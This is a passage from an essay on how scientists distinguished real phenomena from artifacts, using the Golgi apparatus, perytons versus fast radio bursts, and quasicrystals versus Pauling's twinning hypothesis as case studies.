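In 1954 several groups published electron micrographs of a stack of smooth, flattened sacs, which they called lamellae, surrounded by small bubbles of membrane. Marilyn Farquhar and Palade, who had by then changed his mind, review this work in "The Golgi Apparatus (Complex)—(1954–1981)—from Artifact to Center Stage", a chapter of Gall, Porter and Siekevitz's *Discovery in Cell Biology* (1981). They give Albert Dalton and Marie Felix most of the credit for persuading other scientists. Dalton and Felix showed that different types of cell had the same parts, in varying amounts and arrangements. They also found metallic osmium in the lamellae of cells stained by the traditional method, which connected the new pictures with half a century of work under the light microscope.

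Lacy stained limpet nerve cells with osmium by a traditional recipe and examined them with light and electron microscopes. The electron microscope showed osmium lying unevenly on strands or lamellae. Droplets and mitochondria, visible in the same preparations, were clearly separate from the apparatus, so the position of the osmium ruled out both Baker's theory and Thomas's for these cells. In cells so full of droplets that the light microscope had shown no apparatus, the electron microscope revealed a small one at one side of the nucleus. At least some of the stain's apparent failures were therefore cells in which the apparatus was hard to see.

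The micrographs were weaker evidence against Palade and Claude's myelin explanation, because myelin figures are also layered and the cells in the pictures had been fixed with osmium tetroxide. Mazzarello and colleagues say that the earliest electron microscope studies had supported this explanation. Wischnitzer supported his own theory of scattered lipid by citing the lamellae that Fritiof Sjöstrand and V. Hanzon published in 1954.

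Some of the missing evidence came from fresh cells. *The Electron Microscope and the Golgi Substance*, a notice in the US journal *Public Health Reports*, describes how Dalton and Felix of the National Cancer Institute photographed the apparatus in unstained cells from mice and rats. Wischnitzer raised a reasonable objection to their photograph. They had used a 4% salt solution, more than four times as concentrated as body fluid, and he thought it might have drawn the mitochondria together into a network, since the photograph showed few of them and the edge of the cell looked distorted.

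By 1957, however, Lacy could cite several reports of the apparatus in living vertebrate cells, and others in freeze-dried cells. Freeze-drying removes water from frozen tissue as vapour, so the lipids have little chance to move and no fixative or alcohol acts on the wet cell. Chemical fixation could not explain an apparatus that was also present in living and freeze-dried cells. Nanninga later made much the same comparison when he froze bacteria without fixing them, and most of the mesosomes disappeared.

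### Isolation and the route out of the cell

The first attempt to isolate the Golgi apparatus produced a chemical artifact. In 1954 W. C. Schneider and E. L. Kuff broke up cells from the rat epididymis, a tube that stores sperm, and separated the parts in a centrifuge. Their Golgi material unexpectedly seemed to contain DNA. According to Farquhar and Palade's 1981 chapter, carbohydrates in the apparatus had interfered with the test for DNA.

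Later groups checked their material with the electron microscope, but they still had to recognise the apparatus by its shape. Becca Fleischer, Sidney Fleischer and H. Ozawa then found a high concentration of galactosyltransferase, an enzyme that attaches the sugar galactose to other molecules, in Golgi material from liver. Other membranes seemed to lack it, so researchers could use the enzyme instead of pictures to measure how well they had isolated the apparatus. The marker was imperfect, because some recognisable pieces of the apparatus lacked the enzyme, and 40 to 50% of the enzyme's activity turned up in material that nobody could identify.

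Experiments on intact cells pointed to the same function. *The Golgi apparatus* (Farquhar and Palade, 1998) describes how Charles Leblond and colleagues gave cells radioactive glucose and galactose and found that the apparatus took them up. Contamination of the isolated material by other membranes could have distorted the enzyme measurements, but it could not have affected Leblond's result because his cells were whole.

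James Jamieson and Palade followed proteins through cells from the guinea pig pancreas, which secretes digestive enzymes. They briefly supplied the cells with radioactive leucine, a building block of proteins, then replaced it with ordinary leucine. Any protein made during the first period was therefore radioactive. They fixed samples at intervals and covered thin slices with photographic emulsion, in which radioactivity produces dark grains.

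The proteins began in the rough endoplasmic reticulum, the membranes where the cell makes proteins for export, and moved to the Golgi region. After 20 minutes with ordinary leucine, the grains were most common over the enzyme-concentrating compartments beside the Golgi stack. The storage granules were still unlabeled, and their radioactivity peaked at 60 to 80 minutes. Chemicals that cut off the cell's energy supply stopped the proteins from reaching the Golgi region. Macmillan's *Classic Experiment 14-1* calls this transport the first function assigned to the apparatus. It also points out how much the choice of cell helped, because a cell that made more proteins for its own use would have had radioactivity in many other places.

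All the samples went through the same fixation, so the difference in where the radioactivity was at 20 and 80 minutes must come from what the cells did before fixation. This is strong evidence that the proteins pass through a real compartment, though the fixative could still have altered the compartment's exact shape.

### How accurate Golgi's picture was

Golgi's stain gave an incomplete picture. When Daniel Friend adapted the metal stain for the electron microscope, the metal filled only the one or two sacs nearest the side where proteins enter the stack. Farquhar and Palade wrote in 1998 that the chemical reason was still unknown. The network Golgi saw seems to have been partly real. *The Golgi apparatus: adaptations to neuronal shape and functions* (2025) explains that neighbouring stacks in most mammalian cells join side to side into a ribbon, which could easily look like a network of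 threads under a light microscope. Fruit flies and nematode worms do not have this ribbon, so some of the variation that made biologists suspicious was real.

Fixation can also distort the apparatus. *Golgi apparatus analyzed by cryo-electron microscopy* (Han, Bouchet-Marquis and colleagues, 2013) describes its membranes as delicate and prone to fixation artifacts, and recommends rapid freezing instead. The methods it covers include frozen sections like those in which Dubochet's group found no mesosomes. The Golgi apparatus still appears in these sections, though its details may differ from those in fixed cells.

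### Why the mesosome failed and the Golgi apparatus did not

In *The Epistemology of Evidence in Cognitive Neuroscience*, the philosopher William Bechtel writes that scientists judge a new technique, before they understand how it works, by whether its results show a clear and repeatable pattern, agree with those of other techniques, and fit plausible theories. In the 1960s the mesosome did well on all three criteria. Forty years earlier, the Golgi apparatus had done badly on at least the first. Someone applying these criteria at those times could therefore have accepted the mesosome, which is an artifact, and rejected the Golgi apparatus, a real organelle.

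Agreement between techniques is much more informative when they do not share the suspect step. *Ribosomes or the particles of Palade* quotes Palade on "the perennial and arduous question of artifact versus reality" and notes that he checked ribosomes, the small particles on which cells make proteins, with two different fixatives. This test could expose an artifact peculiar to one fixative, but mesosomes had passed it too. Examining cells that have never been fixed is a better test, and the Golgi apparatus had passed it by 1957.

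Most biologists accepted that the Golgi apparatus was real before its function was proved, so that proof cannot explain why they changed their minds. Farquhar and Palade wrote in a 1981 chapter that even the most sceptical had accepted the apparatus by 1963, and that most of the work establishing its functions was done in the following decade. Before that work, electron microscopists could say little more than that secretion granules formed near it. Independent methods were therefore enough to make a good case that the apparatus existed.

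Later work made the case for the Golgi apparatus much stronger, largely by adding independent methods. Researchers could measure an enzyme in broken, unfixed cells and follow proteins over time in whole cells. A proposed function alone would have added little, since the mesosome had several proposed functions but no known enzyme of its own.

Researchers can attribute the wrong function to a real structure. Alex Novikoff noticed that an enzyme of the lysosomes, the compartments where cells digest material, was concentrated in an unusual sac at one side of the Golgi stack. He argued for years that the cell sent such enzymes to the sac directly from the endoplasmic reticulum, bypassing the rest of the stack. Other researchers eventually showed that the enzymes go through the Golgi apparatus like other proteins. The sac was real, and biologists now regard it as part of the region where the apparatus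 sorts proteins by destination.

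## Perytons from a microwave oven and fast radio bursts from other galaxies

In 2007, astronomers reported the first fast radio burst, a flash of radio waves lasting a few thousandths of a second. Within a few years, many suspected that it was interference from something on Earth. Like the biologists who doubted the Golgi apparatus, they risked dismissing a real phenomenon as an artifact. They had better reason for doubt, because the telescope that recorded the burst was also picking up very similar signals from nearby microwave ovens, though the source was not known at first. Finding the ovens did not show that the burst was real, and most of the evidence for that came from other telescopes.

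### Dispersion

In empty space, radio waves of every frequency travel at the same speed. The thin gas between stars and galaxies contains free electrons, which slow low frequencies more than high ones. A sharp pulse from a distant source therefore arrives as a sweep, with the high frequencies first. Astronomers call this dispersion. The delay between two frequencies is approximately

delay in milliseconds = 4.15 × DM × (1/f₁² − 1/f₂²)

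where f₁ is the lower frequency and f₂ the higher one, both in gigahertz (GHz). DM is the dispersion measure, the average number of free electrons per cubic centimetre along the path multiplied by the length of the path in parsecs (a parsec is 3.26 light years).

Suppose a telescope records a pulse with a DM of 375 between 1.2 and 1.5 GHz. The difference between 1/1.2² (0.694) and 1/1.5² (0.444) is 0.25, so the delay is 4.15 × 375 × 0.25, or about 390 milliseconds. Astronomers usually measure the delay to find the DM, which they can then use to estimate a distance. *The discovery and significance of fast radio bursts* (Lorimer, McLaughlin and Bailes, 2024) gives a rough calculation. The space between galaxies contains about one free electron per cubic metre, so if a pulse has a DM of 330 after astronomers subtract our own galaxy's share, it has crossed about 330 million parsecs, or a billion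 light years.

### The Lorimer burst

Ash Narkevic, an undergraduate at West Virginia University, found the first burst in old recordings from Parkes, a 64-metre radio telescope in Australia. Its receiver has 13 beams, which record neighbouring patches of sky at once. A recording from July 2001 contained a pulse less than 5 milliseconds long with a DM of 375. The Milky Way should contribute only about 25 in that direction, so the pulse seemed to come from far outside it. Astronomers named it the Lorimer burst after Narkevic's supervisor, Duncan Lorimer.

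The software had discarded the strongest recording of the pulse as interference. It rejected any moment when the total signal in a beam was too far from the usual level, and in one beam the pulse was bright enough to saturate the electronics. Narkevic and Lorimer first noticed the pulse in neighbouring beams, where it was weaker.

Lorimer, Bailes and colleagues (2007), in *A bright millisecond radio burst of extragalactic origin*, gave several reasons for thinking the pulse came from space. Its delay closely followed the dispersion formula, which they thought a transmitter was very unlikely to imitate. The pulse was also broader at lower frequencies, by about as much as scattering in turbulent gas would make it. And it appeared in only three adjacent beams while the telescope was pointing about 60 degrees above the horizon, whereas a transmitter on the ground should have appeared in more.

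They were also puzzled by its brightness. It was over 100 times brighter than the faintest pulse they could have detected. Most kinds of astronomical source produce many faint signals for every bright one, but the astronomers found no fainter bursts in the survey and no second burst in 90 hours of observations of the same part of the sky.

### Similar signals in every beam

Sarah Burke-Spolaor and her colleagues searched 1,078 hours of Parkes recordings made between 1998 and 2003 for more bursts. *Radio Bursts with Extragalactic Spectral Characteristics Show Terrestrial Origins* (2010) reported 16 pulses that swept from high to low frequencies much as the Lorimer burst had. The team named the pulses perytons, after a mythical winged elk that casts the shadow of a man.

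Each peryton appeared in all 13 beams at roughly similar strength. A distant source in front of the dish can appear that way in at most three beams, so the signals must have been leaking in from the side. Some also did not fit the dispersion formula, including one with a sharp kink in its sweep, and all of them arrived during the day. Burke-Spolaor and her colleagues concluded that they came from Earth.

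The Lorimer burst took 355 milliseconds to cross the receiver's band, and most perytons took about 360, which cast doubt on the burst. (The 355 is less than the 390 in the example above because the band was slightly narrower.) If the burst came from another galaxy, the match was a coincidence, but not an extraordinary one. The perytons clustered around a DM of 400, and the 2007 search covered DMs from 0 to 500. If a real burst was equally likely to have any DM in that range, it would have landed as close to 400 as the Lorimer burst did about one time in ten.

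The perytons did more to weaken the argument that nothing on Earth could imitate dispersion. Astronomers had assumed that such a sweep was almost impossible without a cosmic source, which made the likelihood ratio very high, but they now had 16 examples. The imitation did not have to be exact. In the example above, a dispersed pulse reaches the middle of the band, 1.35 GHz, about 162 milliseconds after it appears at the top. A signal that drifted down at a steady rate would get there after about 195 milliseconds. The 33-millisecond difference would be hard to see because the perytons were 30 to 50 milliseconds wide. The search software also looked for signals that fitted the dispersion formula, so it was more likely to pick out good imitations.

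The burst still differed from the perytons in two ways. Its strength in each beam was what a source straight ahead of the telescope would produce, and it was only about half as wide as a peryton. Burke-Spolaor and her colleagues considered the question open. Astronomers found no other convincing burst from outside our galaxy for more than five years after the 2007 report, and scepticism grew.

Burke-Spolaor and her colleagues also argued, reasonably but wrongly, that the perytons came from at least 4 km away, which seemed to rule out equipment at the observatory. The signals had the same pattern of bright and dim patches in all 13 beams, and the team calculated the distance by assuming that the pattern arose because the waves had reached the telescope by several paths. The calculation does not apply if the source itself produced the pattern. The team suspected the weather too, because four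 of the five separate occasions on which perytons appeared were in late June or early July, but five occasions are too few to show that perytons were seasonal.

Other astronomers suggested lightning, meteors and aircraft. *What Perytons Aren't, and Might Be* (2014) included microwave ovens, fluorescent lamps and circuit breakers in a list of speculative possibilities. It noted that the Allen Telescope Array in California had recorded no perytons, though it should have detected about ten if they were as common there as at Parkes.

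### The ovens at Parkes

In December 2014 the observatory installed a monitor that recorded interference from 0.4 to 3 GHz, a much wider range than the telescope's receiver covered. The telescope then picked up three perytons, on 19, 22 and 23 January 2015. Petroff, Keane and colleagues describe how they used the monitor to trace them in *Identifying the source of perytons at the Parkes radio telescope* (2015).

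During all three perytons, the monitor recorded a strong signal between 2.3 and 2.5 GHz, a range used by microwave ovens and wireless internet. An identical monitor 400 km away recorded a similar signal during the first peryton but not the other two, so Petroff and her colleagues attributed that match to chance. A telescope in India was watching the same part of the sky during the third peryton and detected nothing. The source therefore had to be near Parkes.

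Signals near 2.4 GHz were common at the site, and the monitor recorded several hundred in less than eight weeks, mostly between 9 a.m. and 5 p.m. It is still unlikely that all three matches at Parkes were accidental, since 500 such signals lasting 30 seconds each would have filled only about 1% of working hours. But the matches did not show that an oven was responsible, because people use many appliances during the working day.

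Petroff and her colleagues found 21 more perytons in older recordings, which brought the total at Parkes to 46. The perytons clustered during office hours, especially around lunchtime, while the fast radio bursts known by then were spread evenly through the day.

The researchers first tried to make a peryton on 27 February, when they put mugs of water in three ovens on the site and ran them for 10 to 60 seconds at a time. They detected one peryton while testing the oven in the telescope's tower, which was confusing because the tower was shielded and the dish blocked the path to the receiver. They later learned that somebody had been using the staff kitchen's oven at the same time. On 12 March they pointed the telescope in directions where perytons had been frequent, ran the ovens again and detected nothing.

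In these tests they had let the ovens finish, but on 17 March they stopped them by opening the door. The staff kitchen's oven produced three bright perytons at the exact moments when the door opened, with apparent DMs of 410, 410 and 400. Similar tests with an oven previously installed in the visitors' centre produced six, with apparent DMs from about 190 to 260. Opening the door produced a peryton about half the time. An oven heats food with a magnetron, which seems to emit a brief signal at around 1.4 GHz as it shuts down. The metal case normally keeps this signal in, but it can escape if someone opens the door early.

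Imitating a phenomenon does not always explain it, as Palade and Claude's artificial Golgi networks had shown. The ovens were a much better explanation because they also accounted for details the researchers had not set out to reproduce. Perytons had two common DMs, around 200 and 400, and the two ovens gave roughly those values. Almost all the perytons with a DM above 300 had occurred when the telescope's position left a clear line from the staff kitchen to the receiver. The five perytons detected at weekends, when the kitchen was generally empty, all had lower DMs.

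On 23 June 1998 the telescope had recorded 16 perytons in seven minutes, and eight of the 15 gaps between them were within 0.3 seconds of 22 seconds. This closely matches the kitchen oven, which switches its magnetron on and off in a 22-second cycle when running at less than full power. But nobody could have opened the door that regularly, and the signal should not escape while the door is shut. Petroff and her colleagues guessed that a piece of foil had caught in the door and acted as an antenna, but they had no good way to test this. They also could not explain why the magnetron's signal sweeps down in frequency as it does.

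The ovens could not easily have produced the Lorimer burst. The telescope was pointing almost due south, and the dish completely blocked the line from the staff kitchen to the receiver. There was a clear line from the visitors' centre, but the burst's DM did not match that oven, and the centre was closed at 5:50 in the morning. A signal from an oven should also have appeared in all 13 beams, and the burst did not. This is good evidence against the known ovens but weaker evidence against other kinds of interference, since until 2015 nobody had known that ovens could produce such signals either.

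### Detections at other telescopes

By then astronomers had independent reasons to think the bursts were real. In 2013 Dan Thornton, a PhD student at Manchester, and his colleagues reported four more from Parkes, recorded with newer equipment that measured the sweep more precisely. Their DMs ran from 521 to 1,072, far from the perytons' DMs. But every convincing burst had come from one telescope and one receiver, so a single fault could have produced them all.

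Arecibo, a 305-metre telescope in Puerto Rico, was the first telescope other than Parkes to detect a fast radio burst. Spitler, Cordes and colleagues (2014), in *Fast Radio Burst Discovered in the Arecibo Pulsar ALFA Survey*, found the burst in a recording from 2 November 2012 and named it FRB 121102 after that date. It appeared in only one of the receiver's seven beams. Its DM was 557, about three times the maximum the Milky Way should contribute in that direction. Matthew Bailes, one of the discoverers of the Lorimer burst, recalls that when he saw Laura Spitler present the data, he felt like leaping on stage and hugging her.

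A fault peculiar to Parkes could not have caused the Arecibo burst. But the two searches shared a weakness, which Spitler and colleagues acknowledged. Both selected signals that fitted the dispersion formula, and Arecibo's band was barely wide enough to show the curve of the sweep. A kind of interference that occurs at both sites could in principle have passed both searches, though at Arecibo it would also have had to appear in a single beam.

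*A Repeating Fast Radio Burst* (Spitler, Scholz and colleagues, 2016) reports ten more bursts from the same source, which the Arecibo telescope detected in May and June 2015. They had the same DM as the first burst and, to within the accuracy of the measurement, came from the same place in the sky. A transmitter on the ground does not keep a fixed position among the stars as the Earth turns, so the bursts were very difficult to explain as interference. For this source, the repetition also ruled out explanations in which the burst destroys its source, such as a collision between two neutron stars (the small, dense remains of large stars). Astronomers later detected the source with the Green Bank Telescope in West Virginia too, according to the review *Fast Radio Bursts* (2019).

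Because the bursts repeated, astronomers could try to locate their source precisely. A single dish gives only a rough position, but an array can locate a source much more accurately by comparing how a wave reaches each dish. Burke-Spolaor and her colleagues had argued in 2010 that arrays would be needed to settle where such signals came from. In *The direct localization of a fast radio burst and its host*, Chatterjee, Law and colleagues (2017) watched FRB 121102 for 83 hours with the Very Large Array in New Mexico and detected nine bursts. They measured its position to about 0.1 arcseconds, roughly a thousand times more precisely than Arecibo could.

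The Arecibo telescope was also observing during three of these bursts and detected one of them. The two telescopes were recording different frequencies, and the arrival times agreed once the researchers corrected for dispersion and for the time light takes to travel between the sites. A faint smudge of visible light lay at the measured position. Other astronomers showed that it was a small galaxy whose light had travelled for more than two billion years to reach Earth.

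A repeating source might still have been something different from the Lorimer burst, which nobody has seen again. *A single fast radio burst localized to a massive galaxy* (2019) helped to address this doubt by reporting the location of a burst that had not been seen to repeat. The Australian array ASKAP recorded the burst, and the researchers located it to about 0.12 arcseconds, in a distant galaxy much larger than the host of FRB 121102.

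With several host galaxies known, astronomers could test whether the delay came from gas between galaxies. If it did, bursts from more distant galaxies should generally have higher DMs. In 2020 a team led by Jean-Pierre Macquart, who had co-authored the peryton paper with Burke-Spolaor, found this pattern. Astronomers measure a galaxy's distance from its visible light, which interference in a radio receiver cannot affect, so the DMs of artifacts would not be expected to rise with distance.

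### The magnetar burst and the current count

On 28 April 2020, two instruments, CHIME in Canada and STARE2 in the United States, detected a very bright radio burst from SGR 1935+2154, a magnetar in our own galaxy. A magnetar is a neutron star with an extremely strong magnetic field. X-ray detectors also recorded a burst from the magnetar. *A peculiar hard X-ray counterpart of a Galactic fast radio burst* (2020) reports that two peaks in the X-rays matched the two pulses in the radio burst to within 2 milliseconds, after correction for dispersion. Radio interference would not produce X-rays, so the radio burst is very unlikely to be an artifact.

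This burst also gave astronomers a likely source for at least some of the others. *Implications of a "Fast Radio Burst" from a Galactic Magnetar* (2020) calculates that the burst released at least about a tenth of the radio energy of the weakest burst then known from another galaxy. Abbott, Andersen and colleagues (2026), in *The Second CHIME/FRB Catalog of Fast Radio Bursts*, say that most of the distant bursts have a million to a billion times the radio luminosity of bursts in our galaxy. They think that neutron stars probably cause many fast radio bursts, but that other kinds of source may exist.

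Their catalogue lists 4,539 bursts that CHIME detected between July 2018 and September 2023. These came from 3,641 sources, 83 of which are known to repeat. The number of sources better indicates how common the phenomenon is, because a few very active sources have each produced many bursts.

Interference remains a daily problem. CHIME sends automatic alerts within seconds of a possible burst, before anyone has checked it. During the period the catalogue covers, the team confirmed 1,109 of these alerts and retracted 89, so about 7% were false (the paper gives 9%). Two people check every candidate before it enters the catalogue. They disagreed about 187 candidates, and a more experienced team member accepted 97 of those as real.

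The catalogue also leaves out any burst with a DM low enough to be produced within the Milky Way, or with a known source there. This removes ordinary pulses from neutron stars in our galaxy, which are easy to confuse with distant bursts. It also removes the 2020 magnetar burst, which is some of the best evidence for what causes the distant ones.

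## Quasicrystals and the claim that they were twinned crystals

In 1982 the Israeli materials scientist Dan Shechtman found an alloy whose atoms seemed to have an order that was impossible according to textbooks. For several years many crystallographers, above all the chemist Linus Pauling, thought that ordinary crystals joined at angles had produced the evidence. They were wrong, like the biologists who had doubted that the Golgi apparatus existed, but in this case both sides accepted that the microscope had recorded the pattern accurately.

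### Diffraction, symmetry and twins

A diffraction pattern records the directions in which a specimen scatters a beam of X-rays or electrons. Waves scattered by different atoms reinforce each other in some directions and cancel in others. If the atoms lie in regularly spaced layers, the scattered waves form narrow beams and the detector records sharp spots. A disordered solid such as glass gives blurred rings. The spots show the spacing of the layers and the symmetry of their arrangement, but not individual atoms. A pattern has fivefold symmetry if it looks the same after a turn of 72 degrees, a fifth of a circle.

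Crystallographers then defined a crystal as a solid in which one block of atoms, the unit cell, repeats at equal intervals in three dimensions. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Discovery of Quasicrystals* (2011) outlines a short proof that such a structure cannot have fivefold symmetry. If it had one fivefold axis (a line about which a turn of 72 degrees changes nothing), repetition would give it many parallel ones. Take two of them, A and B, that are as close together as any in the crystal, at a distance a. Turning the crystal by 72 degrees about A carries B to a new place, which must also be a fivefold axis. Turning it by 72 degrees the other way about B carries A to another. The distance between the two new axes is

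a × (1 − 2 cos 72°) = 0.38a

This contradicts the assumption that no two axes are closer than A and B. With fourfold symmetry the angle is 90 degrees and the distance between the new axes is again a, so there is no contradiction. Tenfold symmetry is impossible too, because two turns of 36 degrees make one of 72.

Ordinary crystals can appear to have the forbidden symmetry when they twin, or grow together at a fixed angle. Cahn (2001), in *Quasicrystals*, describes a common kind of twin in cubic crystals in which each crystal forms a wedge of 70.53 degrees. Five wedges nearly fill a circle, and a little strain or extra material closes the remaining gap of about 7 degrees. A beam that covers all five produces five overlapping ordinary patterns, which combine to show a fivefold symmetry that none of the individual crystals has.

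### Shechtman's checks

Shechtman was on leave from the Technion in Haifa at the US National Bureau of Standards, where John Cahn had invited him to study rapidly cooled aluminium alloys. The molten metal froze into a ribbon when dropped onto a cool, spinning disk. On 8 April 1982 he was examining a ribbon with six aluminium atoms for every manganese atom when he noticed a grain that looked unusually dark because it was scattering so many electrons out of the beam. Its diffraction pattern had rings of ten sharp spots. He wrote "10 Fold ???" in his notebook. According to Physics Today's *Nobel Prize in Chemistry honors the discovery of quasicrystals* (2011), he counted the spots clockwise and then counterclockwise.

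When Shechtman tilted the grain, he found more axes that gave tenfold patterns, along with threefold and twofold axes, all at the angles of an icosahedron, a solid with 20 triangular faces. The axes that give tenfold patterns are actually fivefold, but each spot in the pattern has a partner on the opposite side of the centre. Munro's *Quasicrystals* quotes Cahn's first response: "Go away, Dany. These are twins and that's not terribly interesting."

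If the grain consisted of twins, each diffraction spot should have come from only some parts of it. Shechtman checked this with dark-field images, in which the microscopist blocks every beam except the one that makes a chosen spot. Only the parts of the specimen that contribute to that spot then look bright. The whole grain lit up for every spot he chose.

He also narrowed the electron beam. If twinning caused the extra symmetry, it should have disappeared once the beam fit inside a single twin, but it did not. Accounts differ on how narrow the beam was. Physics Today says it was 20 nanometres across, and Munro says the symmetry persisted down to about 10. A review by Shechtman, reprinted by Shechtman and Horowitz (1986) in *Studies of Icosahedral Quasicrystals*, gives a range of 1.5 to 20 nanometres and may include later experiments. According to the review, the test showed only that if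 the pattern was a composite, the crystals producing it had to be very small.

The original pattern also contained evidence against twins. A periodic crystal gives straight rows of evenly spaced spots, and those rows should survive when several patterns overlap. Shechtman's pattern had no such rows. Instead, the distances between its spots were related by the golden ratio, about 1.618. Gratias and Quiquandon (2019), in *Discovery of quasicrystals*, consider this enough to exclude twins of ordinary crystals. Cahn describes how a crystal with a very large unit cell could still produce the pattern, if the spots that would complete the rows happened to be too weak to see. His group looked for a periodic cell up to 2.5 nanometres wide that would fit the pattern and found none.

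### The delay and the missing theory

Shechtman's results did not appear in print until November 1984. He had no explanation for the pattern, and the specialists he consulted told him it probably came from twins, so he went on to other work. In 1984 Ilan Blech, also of the Technion, proposed a model in which icosahedral clusters of atoms all face the same way but join edge to edge at random. The model gave sharp peaks in the right places, and he and Shechtman wrote a paper. The *Journal of Applied Physics* rejected it because the subject seemed too narrow for its readers, not because of twinning. Cahn then brought in the French crystallographer Denis Gratias, and the four published a three-page paper about the new phase in *Physical Review Letters*.

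Six weeks later Dov Levine and Paul Steinhardt published a theory that they had been developing independently, and gave quasicrystals their name. Their calculated pattern closely matched Shechtman's. Crystallographers knew that periodic structures give sharp spots, and had assumed that only periodic structures do. Cahn gives a simple counterexample:

f(x) = cos x + cos bx, where b is irrational

The function is the sum of two pure waves, so its spectrum has just two sharp lines, but it never repeats. At x = 0 both waves are at their crests and f is 2. For f to reach 2 again, x and bx would both have to be whole multiples of 2π. That is impossible because b would then be a ratio of whole numbers, and b is irrational. This kind of order, called quasiperiodic, is compatible with fivefold symmetry. Much of the argument that Shechtman's claim was improbable had therefore rested on a mathematical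 mistake.

### Pauling's cubic crystals

Pauling, who had won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for his work on chemical bonds, proposed an alternative in *Nature* in October 1985 that combined twinning with a large unit cell. The cell was a cube 2.67 nanometres wide, slightly larger than those Cahn's group had tried, and contained 1,168 atoms. This was a serious hypothesis because metallurgists already knew of alloys with more than a thousand atoms in a cell, fivefold twins were common, and Pauling had often worked out structures correctly by fitting atoms together.

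Pauling based the cell on a powder pattern, which comes from many grains oriented in all directions. The spots from these grains merge into rings, which preserve the spots' distances from the centre but not their directions. He wrote that there was only one chance in 10,000 that the cell was wrong. But a cube that size allows so many rings that, for layers about 0.2 nanometres apart, a typical spacing in metals, they are about 1% apart or less. The measured rings were themselves roughly 1 to 2% wide, so even a wrong cell would have had a ring close to almost any that Pauling needed. Cahn objected that the model could not account for the published pattern from a single grain, which did preserve the directions.

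Pauling replaced this cell with another in *So-called icosahedral and decagonal quasicrystals are twins of an 820-atom cubic crystal* (1987). The new cell was a cube 2.34 nanometres wide, built from clusters of 104 atoms. He said that it agreed with the single-grain electron patterns and high-resolution images as well as the powder data, which, if correct, would answer Cahn's objection. In *Analysis of pulsed-neutron powder diffraction patterns of the icosahedral quasicrystals* (1991), he needed a cube 5.62 nanometres wide with about 12,100 atoms. That cell was for an alloy of palladium, silicon and uranium, so it did not have to match the earlier ones, but it had more than ten times as many atoms as the 1987 cell.

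Twins of any size should have boundaries. In January 1985 Shechtman and his French colleagues took high-resolution images of the alloy, using a technique known to reveal twin boundaries in other materials, and found none. Even areas a few nanometres across reproduced the fivefold pattern. Two other researchers had seen mottling on a scale of about 5 nanometres and interpreted it as tiny crystals. Shechtman's group attributed it to strain and tested this by tilting the specimen. Separate crystals should have lit up one after another, but the bright area moved smoothly.

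Field-ion microscopy provided a more independent check, because it images the atoms at the tip of a metal needle without passing electrons through the specimen. According to Shechtman's review, an early field-ion study found many apparent discontinuities in a heavily strained ribbon, but no twin boundaries. Elswijk, Bronsveld and De Hosson (1988) later used the method to argue directly against Pauling's model in *Field-ion-microscopy contradiction of the quasicrystal model based on twinning*.

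Assuming smaller twins did not make the model work. The widths of the X-ray peaks implied that the atomic order extended over 10 to 30 nanometres. Separate twins would have had to be at least that large to produce such peaks, and the dark-field images should then have shown them. Twins of only 2 or 3 nanometres could have escaped notice, but each would have been about as wide as one of Pauling's unit cells, which is hardly enough to form a crystal. *Comment on 3D Penrose Tiling of the Icosahedral Quasicrystalline Phase* (2015) says that Shechtman's first data could not rule out twinning. That is fair only if twinning includes extremely small twins, which crystallographers did not normally mean by the term.

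### Larger and more perfect quasicrystals

The grains in the first specimens were too small for single-grain X-ray diffraction, and rapid cooling had left defects that broadened the peaks. Blech's random model could still explain peaks of that width, and so could a periodic crystal with a large enough unit cell.

French metallurgists then grew large single grains of an alloy of aluminium, copper and lithium. In 1987, An-Pang Tsai and colleagues in Japan reported a stable quasicrystal of aluminium, copper and iron. Shechtman's alloy turned into ordinary crystals when heated or cooled slowly, but Tsai's could form slowly, with far fewer defects. *Metallography of Quasicrystals in Al-Alloys* describes stable quasicrystals from millimetres to centimetres in size, some shaped like dodecahedra with pentagonal faces.

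Sharper peaks allowed a much better test of the golden ratio. In a periodic crystal, the spots along a row lie at whole-number multiples of one spacing, so the ratio of two distances is always a fraction. Fractions such as 8/5 (1.600), 13/8 (1.625) and 21/13 (1.615) are too close to the golden ratio to tell apart from it in a blurred pattern. Each step to a better fraction makes the unit cell about 1.6 times as wide, so it contains about four times as many atoms. According to Physics Today, Steinhardt, Paul Heiney and colleagues showed that a periodic crystal would need hundreds of thousands of atoms per cell to match the new specimens. The sharp peaks also ruled out Blech's random model, which had given Shechtman the confidence to publish.

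Cahn reports that researchers measured about 1,200 distinct peaks from one grain of an aluminium, copper and iron alloy, and used the quasiperiodic theory to fit every one with a single length and six whole numbers per peak. That fit alone is weak evidence, because six whole numbers can match any position as closely as one likes if they are large enough. The same objection applies to Pauling's powder fit, but the quasiperiodic theory also predicts which peaks will be strong. Gratias and Quiquandon report that X-ray and neutron measurements followed the predicted order of intensities.

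In 1992 the International Union of Crystallography redefined a crystal as any solid with an essentially discrete diffraction pattern, a definition that includes quasicrystals.

### A disputed interpretation

Nobody disputed the diffraction pattern. The French laboratory reproduced it, which showed that Shechtman had not made a mistake at the microscope. This was not evidence against Pauling, because his twinning model was meant to produce the same pattern. For anyone who accepted his fit, the pattern's likelihood ratio between twins and a quasicrystal was close to 1. The useful measurements were those for which the two explanations predicted different results, such as the dark-field images. With N-rays, physicists had needed to find out whether there was any effect at all, so hiding the cause from the observer was the right test. A blind count of Shechtman's ten spots would not have helped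 decide between twins and a quasicrystal, because both explanations were meant to account for the spots.

Gratias and Quiquandon say that the experts Shechtman consulted thought his observations were probably artefacts of twinning. *Nanotechnology and Quasicrystals* (2008) suggests that others must have seen such patterns earlier and dismissed them as an "experimental artifact". The word fits only loosely, because twins would have been in the alloy whether or not anyone looked, and every spot would have correctly recorded one of them. The instrument would have contributed only the overlap, because its beam would have covered several crystals at once. On Feest's account this would still be an artifact, because the conclusion about symmetry assumes that one crystal produced the whole pattern.

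That assumption sometimes fails. Cahn notes that periodic alloys closely related to quasicrystals can form fivefold twins, which are recognizable by their evenly spaced diffraction spots. In one case three quasicrystals had twinned, and their combined pattern appeared to have 30-fold symmetry.

The aluminium-manganese quasicrystal would not have existed without rapid cooling, but that did not make it an artifact. Shechtman's claim was about the ribbon after it had cooled, so how the ribbon came to have its structure did not affect whether the claim was true. Fixation similarly created mesosomes, but those were artifacts because microbiologists had claimed that they exist in living cells. Researchers have since found a natural quasicrystal in eastern Russia.

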